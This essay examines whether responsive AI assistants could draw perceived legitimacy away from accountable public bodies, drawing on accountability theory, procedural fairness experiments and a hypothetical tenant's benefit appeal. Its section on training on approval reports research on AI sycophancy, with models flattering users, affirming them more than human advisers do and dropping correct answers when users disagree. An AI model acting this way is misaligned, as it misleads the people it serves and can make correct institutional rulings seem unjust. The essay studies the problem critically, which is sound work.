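# Responsive AI, accountable institutions and the possible transfer of legitimacy between them

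## Responsiveness, accountability and legitimacy, and the argument that connects them

Legitimacy transfer is the hypothesis that AI systems could win acceptance as rightful authorities at the expense of institutions such as councils, courts and parliaments. It mainly concerns AI assistants, which are general conversational systems, usually made by private companies, that answer almost any question in seconds. Government chatbots, which public bodies offer for their own services, are different because the public body may get the credit for a good answer. Assistants are quick, patient and personal, while public institutions are often slow and impersonal. But citizens have ways to question public institutions and, in many cases, to remove the people in charge. Users cannot vote an assistant out or call it before a parliament.

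In a hypothetical case, a council refuses a tenant housing benefit because her savings are over the limit. She pastes the letter into an AI assistant. Within a minute, it has explained the rule, asked whether all the money is hers and, after she replies that she is holding half of it for her mother, drafted an appeal on that ground. The council takes six weeks to reply, but its letter carries an official's name, a tribunal can overturn the decision, and the councillors have to stand for election.

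Responsiveness means attending to what people want or ask, by listening, explaining or changing what one does. The assistant listens and explains far better than the council, but only the council can change the decision and pay the benefit. Perceived responsiveness is a person's belief that someone or something attended to their wishes, whether or not that happened. In *External efficacy and perceived responsiveness*, Esaiasson, Kölln and Turper (2015) treat how far citizens believe their representatives are sensitive to what they want as a subject in its own right. The belief and the fact can differ a lot. For example, the tenant may feel ignored by an official who is reading her file carefully, or feel heard by a system that has the law wrong.

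### Accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can question the actor, debate the answers and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on this last condition because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

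The council meets all three conditions. It must give the tribunal its reasons for the refusal, and the tribunal can question them and reverse the decision. The assistant appears to do well on information and debate, because it will explain itself to anyone at any length and take every follow-up question. But it owes the tenant no explanation, she has no power over it, and it faces no consequences if the explanation is bad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which turns Bovens's conditions into a grading scale for AI governance, grades as "failing" any arrangement that lacks even one of them. The company behind the assistant does answer to courts and regulators for some things, but it is unlikely to have to answer to this tenant about this letter.

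Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and responsiveness, which are often mistaken for it. Transparency is not enough because publishing documents does not put anyone in front of a forum. Responsiveness involves listening and consulting before a decision, whereas accountability looks back at what someone has done, so it must be possible to identify who did it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies draw their democratic legitimacy from their ability to attribute responsibility correctly. On this account, the name at the bottom of the council's letter matters to the council's legitimacy.

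### Legitimacy and support

Legitimacy has two senses that are easily confused. Normative legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has this right, and that they should obey it even when they dislike the decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, trace the study of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that rulers secure recognition through tradition, charisma or rational appeal. They add that people's willingness to recognise a charismatic leader does not show whether the leader's actions are justifiable. The transfer hypothesis is about perceived legitimacy. People could come to see an assistant as legitimate, and stop seeing a council that way, without any change in either one's right to make decisions.

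Researchers often treat decision acceptance, the willingness to live with a decision one did not want, as a sign of perceived legitimacy. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Rubel and colleagues discuss, proposes a similar normative test, under which an authority is legitimate when people can attribute its unwelcome decisions to "just tough luck". Acceptance is an imperfect sign because the tenant might drop her appeal out of tiredness rather than respect for the tribunal.

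An institution can make a bad decision without losing its standing. The American political scientist David Easton provided the usual terms for explaining this. Specific support is satisfaction with particular results, while diffuse support is lasting attachment to the institution. A tenant who is angry that the council refused her claim has withdrawn specific support. She withdraws diffuse support if she concludes that councils should not decide such claims. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), Easton asked whether Watergate was moving Americans from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. He remarked that the difference in wording may be small, but the leap in attitude can be "traumatic" for a political system.

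Easton described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that keeps short-term annoyance from eroding attachment. If he is right, slow letters from a council should do little lasting harm. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested the idea on 29 waves of a German panel survey that ran from October 2016 to October 2024. Diffuse support was steadier than specific support, but changes in specific support did not systematically come before changes in diffuse support, and the evidence for a buffering reservoir was weak. A change in almost any measure tended to predict later changes in the others in the same direction. The panel covered one country and was not about AI, but the results are a reason not to assume that irritation with a council's delays leaves broader support for the council intact. They equally suggest that a council that speeds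 up could gain broader support as well as satisfaction with its service.

Political scientists also classify legitimacy by where it arises in the process of governing. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from what happens in between. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) judges it by whether the process is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects. For the tenant, the council election is input, the benefit payment is output, and the six weeks, the official's letter and the tribunal are throughput.

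Schmidt thinks more participation can make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation, but throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. A good process seldom persuades the public to forgive bad results, while a bad one casts doubt on everything else. She was writing about the European Union, but if the pattern also holds for a town council, people will notice the delay and give the council little credit for the tribunal. An assistant has no input legitimacy, since no one elected it, but the tenant's dealings with it consist almost entirely of the things the council does worst.

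### Why accountability should produce responsiveness

Democratic theorists do not normally treat responsiveness and accountability as competitors. Robert Dahl (1971) assumed in *Polyarchy* that a key characteristic of democracy is a government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals". He then listed eight institutional guarantees that could keep a government responsive over time, including free and fair elections, freedom to organise and alternative sources of information.

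Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (1999), define responsiveness and accountability more sharply in political terms. A government is responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens have signalled they prefer. It is accountable if citizens can tell whether it is serving them and can keep or remove it accordingly. In *Elections and Representation*, a chapter of the same book, they link the two through anticipation, since governments that expect voters to judge them have a reason to choose policies that voters will judge well. A council leader who expects voters to raise six-week delays at the next election has a reason to shorten them now.

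An unaccountable ruler can be responsive. Manin and colleagues accept that a dictator who knows what people want and seeks to do it can represent them perfectly well, but they object that this depends on who the dictator happens to be. G. Bingham Powell (2004), in *Political Representation in Comparative Politics*, similarly argues that a benevolent dictatorship may match policy to public wishes but has no institution that reliably makes it do so. Powell considers free and competitive national elections the irreplaceable institution. The tenant's assistant is like the benevolent dictator, but without the power. It serves her well today, but she has no vote if the company alters it next month to be curt or to steer her towards a paid service.

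Accountability without responsiveness is at least as common. In *The Quality of Democracy* (2004), Powell follows the chain from citizens' preferences through elections to policy and lists ways to subvert each link, including control over information, bait-and-switch campaigns and politicians who change party after the vote. Manin and colleagues point out that politicians know and do things that citizens cannot observe, or can monitor only with effort. *On Policy Responsiveness* notes that policymakers may have less incentive to act at all when responsibility is unclear. An accountable institution should also sometimes refuse a request, as the council should if the savings really are the tenant's.

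Dahl's phrase about political equals also raises a difficulty that an assistant never faces. Manin and colleagues imagine an electorate of 100 voters that must set social and military spending. Raising both budgets beats raising only the military budget, by 52 votes to 48. Raising only the military budget beats leaving both alone, by 51 to 49. Leaving both alone beats raising both, by 45 to 36, with the rest indifferent. Whichever of these policies the government picks, there is another that more voters prefer to it than oppose in its favor. The assistant serves one user at a time, so it does not have to weigh the tenant's claim against the next tenant's, or against the interests of the people who pay for the benefit. This accounts for some of its advantage over the council.

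### The transfer argument

The full argument has five steps. Each is an empirical claim, so each is presented here with an observation that would refute it.

1. AI assistants respond to people better than public institutions do. This is false if public offices match assistants on speed, clarity and attention when people bring both the same problem, or if the assistants' answers leave people no nearer to a solution.
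2. People who use assistants feel heard. This is false if users rate the answers highly and still report that nobody listened, for instance because they know a machine wrote them.
3. Feeling heard leads people to regard AI as a rightful authority. This is false if people who feel heard by an AI system are no readier than others to accept a decision from it that goes against them. Heavy use and high satisfaction cannot settle the question; it takes an unwelcome decision.
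4. People withdraw that regard from institutions. This is false if, over several years, people who take up assistants keep their attachment to courts and councils, or lose it no faster than similar people who do not.
5. Institutions then lose the cooperation and the complaints that keep them answerable. This is false if people who think less of the council go on voting, complying, appealing and complaining as much as before.

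The argument works only if every step holds. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the full argument would have about a 17% chance. That is a reason to doubt the full argument, though some of its parts could cause harm even if the rest fails.

The step from seeing AI as an authority to thinking less of institutions is probably the easiest to accept without scrutiny. It is not obvious that one body must lose perceived legitimacy when another gains it, since people can respect a doctor and a court at once. The title of a blog post, *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, shows how people can come to assume such a trade-off. Comparing two levels of trust doesn't show whether either affected the other, and elected leaders might have been just as unpopular had chatbots never existed.

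On complaints, the tenant's story counts against the transfer argument. The economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" for leaving a failing organisation and "voice" for complaining to it. The assistant in the story helped the tenant use voice by drafting an appeal, without which the case might never have reached the tribunal. Under the transfer argument, assistants would encourage a kind of exit, in which people stop bothering with the council. Assistants that make appeals easier could instead bring institutions more complaints than they can handle.

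Complaints could also stop without any change in legitimacy. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant, correctly, that her appeal is hopeless and finds her a cheaper flat. Her opinion of the council stays the same, but the council hears nothing from her. If enough people did this, the council would lose information about its failures, and a survey of trust would not show this.

### Trust, advice and the right to rule

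Regarding AI as a rightful authority can look, from outside, like several weaker attitudes. The tenant trusts the assistant as a tool if she expects it to state the savings rule correctly, much as she trusts a calculator. She follows its advice if she sends the appeal it drafted instead of writing her own. She grants it a right to rule only if she thinks its verdict is binding, so that if it had told her the refusal was correct, she and the council would both have had a duty to let the refusal stand. Ordinary use of an assistant hardly ever requires that last attitude. When König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, surveyed Germans about AI with different degrees of decision-making authority, they were sceptical overall.

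Joseph Raz's "service" conception nonetheless links good advice to authority. It holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they work things out for themselves. Rubel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a wildlife guide, who decides when the group must leave the animals because the guide knows the danger and the tourists do not. An assistant that knows benefit law better than any tenant would seem to qualify too. But the guide's authority lasts only as long as the tour. Rubel and colleagues also report an objection from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, that for most political decisions the evidence does not single out a best answer, so no expert can claim to have it. Whether the mother's money counts under the present rule is largely a question for expertise, but how high the savings limit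 should be is a political question that knowledge of benefit law does not answer.

People could also accept an authority without feeling heard by it. Technocracy, or rule by experts, attracts people through the results it promises. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues, in the handbook that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces, compares it with AI-based decision-making on this basis. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, and AI can make those decisions harder to question. Someone could want an AI to decide benefit claims because it seems competent, without caring whether it listens. Legitimacy would shift in that case too, and the council could not prevent it by treating people more courteously.

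Two recent works give reasons to doubt that AI could hold much authority of its own. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people recognise power as legitimate when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. The assistant gives plenty of reasons, but it is hard to identify their author and harder to hold that author to account. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and claims that AI's legitimacy derives entirely from the humans and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. If that is right, a transfer of legitimacy would partly defeat itself, because an AI that decides claims for the council would lose standing along with the council. This objection is weaker for an independent assistant, whose reputation depends little on the council.

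### Where the argument comes from

The transfer argument draws on several separate literatures rather than a founding text: social psychologists' experiments on listening and fair treatment, political scientists' work on support for institutions, and newer writing on AI and democracy. The writing on AI and democracy contains several parts of the argument but does not connect them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), for example, observes that many people see elected governments as unresponsive to the majority, and warns that AI inside government gives officials new ways to deflect blame. It also says that AI, if governments administer it properly, might raise confidence in democracy by improving health, education and other public goods. Research on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, raises a similar concern about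 institutions that no longer need to listen to people.

The closest argument to this one is in an essay by Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, presented on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. They argue that AI systems erode transparency, cooperation, accountability and other features that let universities, the press and the rule of law adapt while staying legitimate. In their account, AI does this damage inside institutions by affecting the relationships between the people in them, so it can happen even if no one prefers AI to those institutions.

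An early article that treats AI, responsiveness and accountability together is by Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger (2020) in *Government Information Quarterly*. They argue that governments need to know what citizens want, that citizens need to know what governments have done, and that AI can make either kind of ignorance better or worse at the input, throughput and output stages. They develop this argument in two contrasting scenarios and conclude that AI does not make democracy obsolete. They see the problems it brings as largely continuous with old problems of transparency and accountability, to which liberal democracy already has important answers, provided that someone builds suitable governance for the technology. Applied to the tenant, their analysis covers what she and the council can find out about each other, but not her feelings about her assistant.

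## How being heard leads people to accept decisions

The transfer argument assumes that feeling heard makes people more willing to accept an authority's decisions. The classic research on this link is about judges, police officers and politicians. Much of it belongs to procedural fairness theory, which holds that people judge a decision partly by how the authority reached it. The theory's best-known proponent is the American psychologist Tom Tyler.

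Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, lists what people look for when they deal with a court. They want to tell their side before anyone decides, which researchers call voice. They want a neutral judge who applies the same rules to everyone, and they want polite treatment that respects their rights. They also look for signs that the judge sincerely means well, such as listening to them and explaining the decision in a way that shows the judge understood what they needed. According to Tyler, many studies have found that these things affect people's willingness to accept a court's decision more than winning does, and that they make even people who lose more willing to accept it. On this theory, the tenant would have taken the council's refusal better if someone there had asked about her mother's money before deciding.

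Tyler relies heavily on interviews. For one study, he and Yuen Huo spoke to 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. These interviews record how fair people thought the procedure was, and people who won may remember it as fairer than people who lost do. Experiments that change the procedure itself avoid this problem, but they used to be rare. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* and found 52 that varied the procedure experimentally. Only three of those specifically tested whether people accepted the decision.

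### Listening, explaining and adapting

*Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) reports one of the few direct tests in politics of whether being heard leads people to accept decisions. It distinguishes three ways for politicians to be responsive. Listening means staying informed about what citizens want. Explaining means giving a credible justification for a decision. Adapting means moving the decision towards what the majority wants, which is what political scientists usually mean by responsiveness. Easton gave a reason to expect listening and explaining to have an effect when he argued in 1965 that people whose demands fail are less frustrated if they know that somebody made an effort and did not ignore them.

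Esaiasson and colleagues propose a model in which responsiveness leads to acceptance in three steps. Politicians act responsively, citizens agree that the politicians took their views into account, and this belief makes citizens more willing to accept the decision. The process can fail at the second step if citizens overlook or misjudge what the politicians did, or at the third if they see it accurately but don't care because they only wanted the policy.

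The researchers tested the model on 975 Swedish adults in the winter of 2010–11. Participants read that politicians were about to make it easier for people from other countries to stay permanently in Sweden. They gave their own opinion of the proposal (52% liked it and 33% did not) and guessed what most citizens thought (71% guessed that most were against it). Each participant then read one of six randomly assigned endings. The politicians either went ahead with the plan or dropped it, and they did so without significant public debate, after closely following a wide debate, or after both following the debate and explaining their own views in it. Participants then rated how responsive the politicians were, how important it was to comply with the decision, how satisfied they were with it and how much they trusted the people who made it.

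The table gives the effect of each feature, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, with the others held constant.

| | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the participant's own view | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Decision matched the supposed majority view | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Politicians listened | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politicians listened and explained | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

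Following the majority did not measurably help the politicians, since none of the figures in that row differs reliably from zero. At first it appeared to add 1.4 points to willingness to comply, but the effect disappeared once Esaiasson and colleagues allowed for participants' own views. People tend to assume that the majority agrees with them, so the initial result reflected pleasure at getting their way rather than respect for majority rule.

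Listening increased compliance and trust a little over a third as much as getting the preferred decision did, but it increased satisfaction only about a ninth as much. The effect of explaining is less clear. The paper groups listening and explaining together as effective forms of communication, but politicians who did both fared about as well as those who only listened, and no participant read about politicians who only explained. Some of the effect attributed to listening may also have come from public debate, since the politicians in the comparison group made their decision without one.

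### Why losers doubt that anyone listened

Participants in the experiment read a plain account of what the politicians had done, but they still judged the politicians' responsiveness partly by whether they got the decision they wanted. Those who got it rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than those who did not, after allowing for what the politicians had done. This difference was nearly as large as the 1.5-point increase from reading that the politicians had listened.

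Esaiasson and colleagues followed a real dispute to see what happens when nobody spells out the politicians' conduct. It took place in an affluent Swedish municipality of 34,000 people, which they call Suburbia. Shortly after the 2010 election, the ruling parties proposed to reorganise the local schools to save money. The plan affected nearly 700 children, and about 500 people signed a petition against it. After months of protest, the politicians compromised and spared some of the schools, which gave roughly half of the protesters what they wanted. The researchers surveyed 214 of the protesting parents in January 2011, before the decision, and again in March.

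All these parents had watched the same politicians go through the same process. Beforehand, 95% of them disliked the proposal; afterwards, 47% were satisfied with the decision. Satisfied parents rated the politicians' responsiveness about 1.7 points higher than dissatisfied parents did, after adjusting for their ratings in January. They also became happier with local democracy, and most of that gain was associated with their higher ratings of responsiveness. To protect the parents' privacy, the researchers did not record whose school had been spared, so they used satisfaction as a stand-in for winning. They also measured satisfaction and perceived responsiveness in the same survey, so it is hard to be sure which came first. The experiment supports their interpretation that the outcome affects how responsive people think the politicians were.

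Disappointed parents were not noticeably less satisfied with local democracy after the decision than before it. They were already unhappy in January, so their satisfaction may have had little room to drop, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that each refusal gradually weakens an institution's standing.

The bias extends well beyond Sweden. Hillen, Steiner and Landwehr (2024), in *Perceptions of policy responsiveness*, combined survey answers from almost 50,000 people in 28 European democracies with expert estimates of their governments' positions. The survey asked whether the government changes its policies in response to what most people think. People whose own views were close to the government's rated it as more responsive, both on the general left–right scale and on redistribution, European integration and social questions. Because the question was about the majority, the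 government's distance from the median citizen, who has half the population on either side, should have mattered more. It mattered only on the left–right scale, and only to people who were themselves far from the government. Hillen and colleagues suggest that people may assume most others agree with them, or may answer a question about the majority as if it were about themselves.

The University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*, on later work by Esaiasson with researchers in Bergen and Leuven, says that a government will struggle to deal with the problems it faces if the losing side routinely claims that the other side won unfairly.

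### Listening without giving way

A British experiment offers more encouraging evidence about adapting decisions to public wishes, but less encouraging evidence about listening. In *Decision responsiveness and the legitimacy of public agencies*, Seyd, Cichocka and Panayiotou (2022) asked 401 people to read a news story about a council deciding whether to allow a mobile phone mast that most residents opposed. In some versions, the council held open meetings. In others it did not, and residents' views emerged through a radio phone-in. The council then either rejected the mast, as the majority wanted, or approved it. In some versions, it also followed advice from independent scientists, which represented acting in residents' interests rather than on their wishes. Participants then rated the council on a ten-point scale that combined trust, acceptance and legitimacy.

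Following the majority added 1.1 points to the council's rating, consulting residents added 0.9 and acting on the scientists' advice added 0.7. The effect of consulting depended on whether the council then did as residents wished. Consulting raised its rating from 5.6 to 7.1 when it did, but only from 5.2 to 5.4 when it overrode them.

This seems to contradict the Swedish finding that adapting brings no benefit. Seyd and colleagues even found that adapting helped most among people who disliked the decision, whose ratings rose from 3.9 when the council overrode the majority to 6.4 when it followed the majority. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two ratings come from different kinds of people. Those who disliked the decision when the council overrode the majority were opponents of the mast, probably only around thirty people, since 84% of participants favoured phone masts.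 Those who disliked it when the council followed the majority were supporters. The result for consulting is easier to trust. Among people who disliked the decision, consulting raised the rating from 5.3 to 6.8. But most of them were mast supporters who had read that residents voted against the mast at well-attended meetings, so they may have been responding to proof that they were outnumbered rather than to the council's willingness to listen.

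Appeals to the public interest had no effect on people who disliked the decision. The scientists' advice raised the council's rating from 5.1 to 6.3 among participants who agreed with the decision, but left it at about 6 among those who disagreed.

Consulting people and then overriding them can also backfire, which psychologists call the frustration effect. Seyd and colleagues found no sign of it, but the mast in their study was imaginary, so their participants would not have to live near it. They suggest that frustration sets in when people have something personally at stake, as in laboratory games about dividing money. The tenant does have something at stake, so a council that interviewed her at length and then sent the same refusal might have done better not to interview her.

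### How much procedure matters beside the outcome

Tyler says that fair procedure matters more than winning, but the Swedish immigration experiment found the reverse. The most thorough attempt to settle this is a set of 28 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues. Some presented imaginary decisions, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave school classes real money, equivalent to about $290 on average, to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and varied how each class decided. Across the experiments, they compared referendums with decisions by experts or representatives, secret with open voting, and decisions with and without prior discussion.

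The paper describes the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but the gap was larger in most of its results. Among travellers at Gothenburg's main station, for instance, the effect of the outcome was 0.40 and that of the procedure was 0.10. In the final experiment, which used 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited panel and a live controversy over whether towns could ban begging, the effects were 0.42 and 0.02.

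That last experiment also shows why changing the procedure did little to raise acceptance. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised people's rating of the fairness of the process by 0.123, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top raised acceptance by 0.467. The referendum therefore raised acceptance through perceived fairness by only 0.123 × 0.467, or about 0.06. It also slightly lowered acceptance in other ways, so its total effect was close to zero. Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.258, about twice as much as the referendum did, and also directly raised acceptance by 0.295.

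Tyler's interviews and these experiments are therefore compatible. In all 27 main experiments, people who thought the process was fair accepted decisions more readily, as Tyler found. But an authority has limited power to make people think a process was fair, because much of their judgment depends on the outcome. Only two of the main experiments varied voice itself. In one, experts decided what to do with the money, either after letting the class discuss it or without a discussion. The discussion made the process seem fairer, but its overall effect on acceptance was too small to distinguish from zero.

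Procedure may still matter more in the tenant's case than in a referendum. The 28 experiments concerned policies that bind everyone, whereas most procedural fairness research, including Tyler's, concerns how an official treats one person. *Will citizens take no for an answer?* (Esaiasson, 2010) reports two experiments of this individual kind, which kept an unfavourable decision constant and varied only how the official behaved. Good conduct made people more willing to accept the refusal, but feeling fairly treated mattered much more. People who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept a refusal however the official treated them. The tenant probably believes she has such a right, because she knows that half of the money belongs to her mother.

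Accepting a single decision is also narrower than thinking well of the institution behind it. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) cites research in which fair outcomes mattered more for people's satisfaction with a result, while fair procedures mattered more for their opinion of the institution responsible. The immigration experiment is broadly consistent with this, since listening increased trust in the politicians more than satisfaction with their decision. In Easton's terms, results would build specific support and procedures would build diffuse support. This is more encouraging for the transfer argument than the small effects on acceptance, because the argument concerns regard for institutions.

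### Stealth democracy

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse doubt that most people want a say. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they argued from a national survey and focus groups that many Americans would rather not take part in political decisions, or even watch others make them. These people want government to work in the background, like a stealth aircraft. Their main worry is that politicians will use power for their own benefit, and they ask for more influence largely to protect themselves against that. They would happily leave decisions to politicians if they could be sure those politicians were not self-serving.

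The stealth democracy argument is a real challenge to the emphasis on voice, but less of one to procedural fairness theory as a whole, which also gives weight to motives. In research on American courts, *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* found that legitimacy depended most on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less on whether courts gave people a voice and decided neutrally. But someone who wants no part in politics can still want a hearing in her own case. The tenant might never attend a council meeting and still resent that nobody asked whose savings they were. The stealth democracy argument is therefore more convincing for decisions about how high the savings limit should be than for the decision on her claim.

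### A responder that rarely has to refuse

Suppose the tenant had taken her letter to a volunteer adviser at a charity. The adviser helps people with their claims but doesn't decide them, and so seldom has to turn anyone down. An AI assistant is in a similar position, if people can feel heard by a machine at all. None of these studies included a responder who helps without deciding, so any prediction about one is an inference.

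People who lose a decision tend to feel less listened to, and this bias should favour the adviser. Even if the adviser and the council official read the file with equal care, the tenant will probably think the adviser listened better, because the adviser gave her what she came for. The official has to refuse some people, and some of them will decide that nobody listened. Better manners at the council would close only part of this gap. If the Swedish results are right, the council also cannot expect much credit for following the majority's wishes on the savings limit.

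But the adviser's popularity may not give her much authority. In the phone mast experiment, consulting people added 1.5 points among those who disliked the decision and only 0.2 among those who liked it. If listening builds legitimacy mainly among people a decision disappoints, an adviser with few disappointed clients has little chance to build any. Her clients may simply like getting help, and their goodwill could fade the first time she tells one of them that the council was right.

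How badly such a refusal would go is uncertain. *High procedural fairness* describes research in which people's support for a decision and for those who made it depended less on a good outcome when the procedure was fair. On that account, clients who saw the adviser as fair would forgive her some bad news. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their experiments and did not find it. A tenant convinced of her moral right to the benefit might not accept a "no" from the adviser any more than from the council. If stealth democracy is right, the adviser's best asset is that she gains nothing from her advice, so a client who discovered that the adviser was earning a commission might stop trusting her, however well she listened.

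In all of these studies, too, the judges, councils and politicians already had the authority to decide. The researchers measured whether listening made people more willing to accept the decisions. They did not test whether listening can give authority to someone who has none, and the adviser would need that authority before her opinion could count as a ruling.

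## Why AI assistants seem more responsive than public offices

An AI assistant seldom has to refuse anyone. It also has advantages that no charity adviser could match. It is available at any hour, an extra conversation costs its maker very little, it can remember what a user wrote last month, and its maker has trained it partly on what users like. A council could buy some of these advantages, but it would still have to choose between people who need its help.

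### Time and cost

The tenant can ask the assistant the same question five times at eleven at night without annoying anyone or making others wait. At the council, every half-hour an official spends on her is half an hour that other claimants do not get. The assistant's maker pays for computing power each time she writes, but this costs far less than half an hour of an official's wages, and the same system can serve thousands of other people at the same time.

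The US Congress illustrates how quickly public demand can exhaust human attention. The average member of the House of Representatives represents 747,184 people, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023). In written testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that about 22% of American adults say they contacted their member in the past year, but put the true share closer to one in seven. If three-quarters of a district's residents are adults, one in seven is about 80,000 people a year, or 320 every working day. Spending ten minutes answering each person would occupy almost seven full-time staff. Neblo notes that even this modest level of contact regularly overwhelms congressional offices.

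More staff or a good assistant on the council's own website would narrow the gap. Cost and opening hours are therefore the differences a public body can most easily remove.

### Training on approval

Companies train assistants partly on human preferences. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same message and pick the one they like better. The company trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well on that model. The people choosing often cannot tell which answer is correct. If they pick the more agreeable answer even slightly more often, the training rewards agreement, and the assistant can end up agreeing with users or flattering them when it should correct them, which researchers call sycophancy. If the tenant asks whether the council has treated her unfairly, she may well prefer an answer that calls the refusal outrageous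 to one explaining that the council applied the rule correctly to the facts it had, even though the explanation is more useful to her.

Tests in 2025 found that AI models were often sycophantic. *PARROT* (2025) summarises *ELEPHANT*, a test that put 10,404 queries to 11 models and found that they affirmed users far more than human advisers did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports another 2025 test, in which models answering medical and mathematical questions were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

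It is less clear that human raters are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers, using an AI grader to score how far each answer sided with the user. In a collection from the AI company Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and raters often favoured agreement when the user was right.

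The averages don't show how sharply the two groups of raters disagreed about the cases that matter most. When users made unjustified claims about morals or their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Companies can apparently reduce flattery somewhat by changing whom they ask to rate answers and how they ask.

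Companies also use AI judges in place of human raters, but these judges can reward sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge do so. They trained a small model with judges that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement, where the user needed correcting, by about 3 percentage points.

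Memory had a larger effect. An assistant that remembers the tenant's mother, her savings and last year's trouble with the landlord helps her by sparing her from explaining it all again. But when the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person wasn't the user, whereas long passages of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. Users may feel known partly because models agree more readily when the context is personal.

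*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as better, were keener to use sycophantic models again, trusted them more and thought them less biased. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), reported that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and weakens people's intentions to act for the benefit of others. Warning users may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done in a personal matter as justified. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

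The measurements of models, unlike the studies of users, may not reflect how users experience the answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the research on models for not checking whether people find the answers sycophantic. An answer that a grader marks as "inappropriate agreement" may seem ordinarily polite to a user.

Sycophancy could also hurt the council directly. If the assistant told a tenant that her weak appeal was strong, the tribunal's correct ruling against her would seem unjust, and she would think less of the tribunal because of the assistant's error. Nobody seems to have tested this, but institutions could lose perceived legitimacy this way even if nobody regarded AI as an authority.

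### Forty flats and a hundred assistants

Suppose a council has 40 empty flats and 100 households have applied for one, so it must refuse 60. Each household also has an AI assistant, which sympathises, explains the rules and drafts an appeal if the council refuses the household. The assistants can help all 100 households, but their help doesn't increase the number of flats.

If ten appeals succeed because the council misread a medical letter, ten households get flats and ten others lose the ones they were about to get. The council has then shared out the flats more fairly, but 60 households still don't have one.

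Now suppose a survey asks all 100 households to rate the council and their assistants from 0 to 10.

| | Households | Rating of the council | Rating of the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a flat | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Refused a flat | 60 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The assistants score 7.8, which is 2.8 points higher than the council, without having housed anyone. If the council became so courteous that every household rated it one point higher, its average would rise only to 6.0. Without that increase, it would need 96 flats to reach 7.8.

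These ratings are invented, but the Swedish immigration experiment found about the same difference in satisfaction with a decision as the five points between the council's winners and losers. The assumption that refused households would still give their assistants a 7 is less certain, because some of them would surely be annoyed with an assistant that had raised their hopes.

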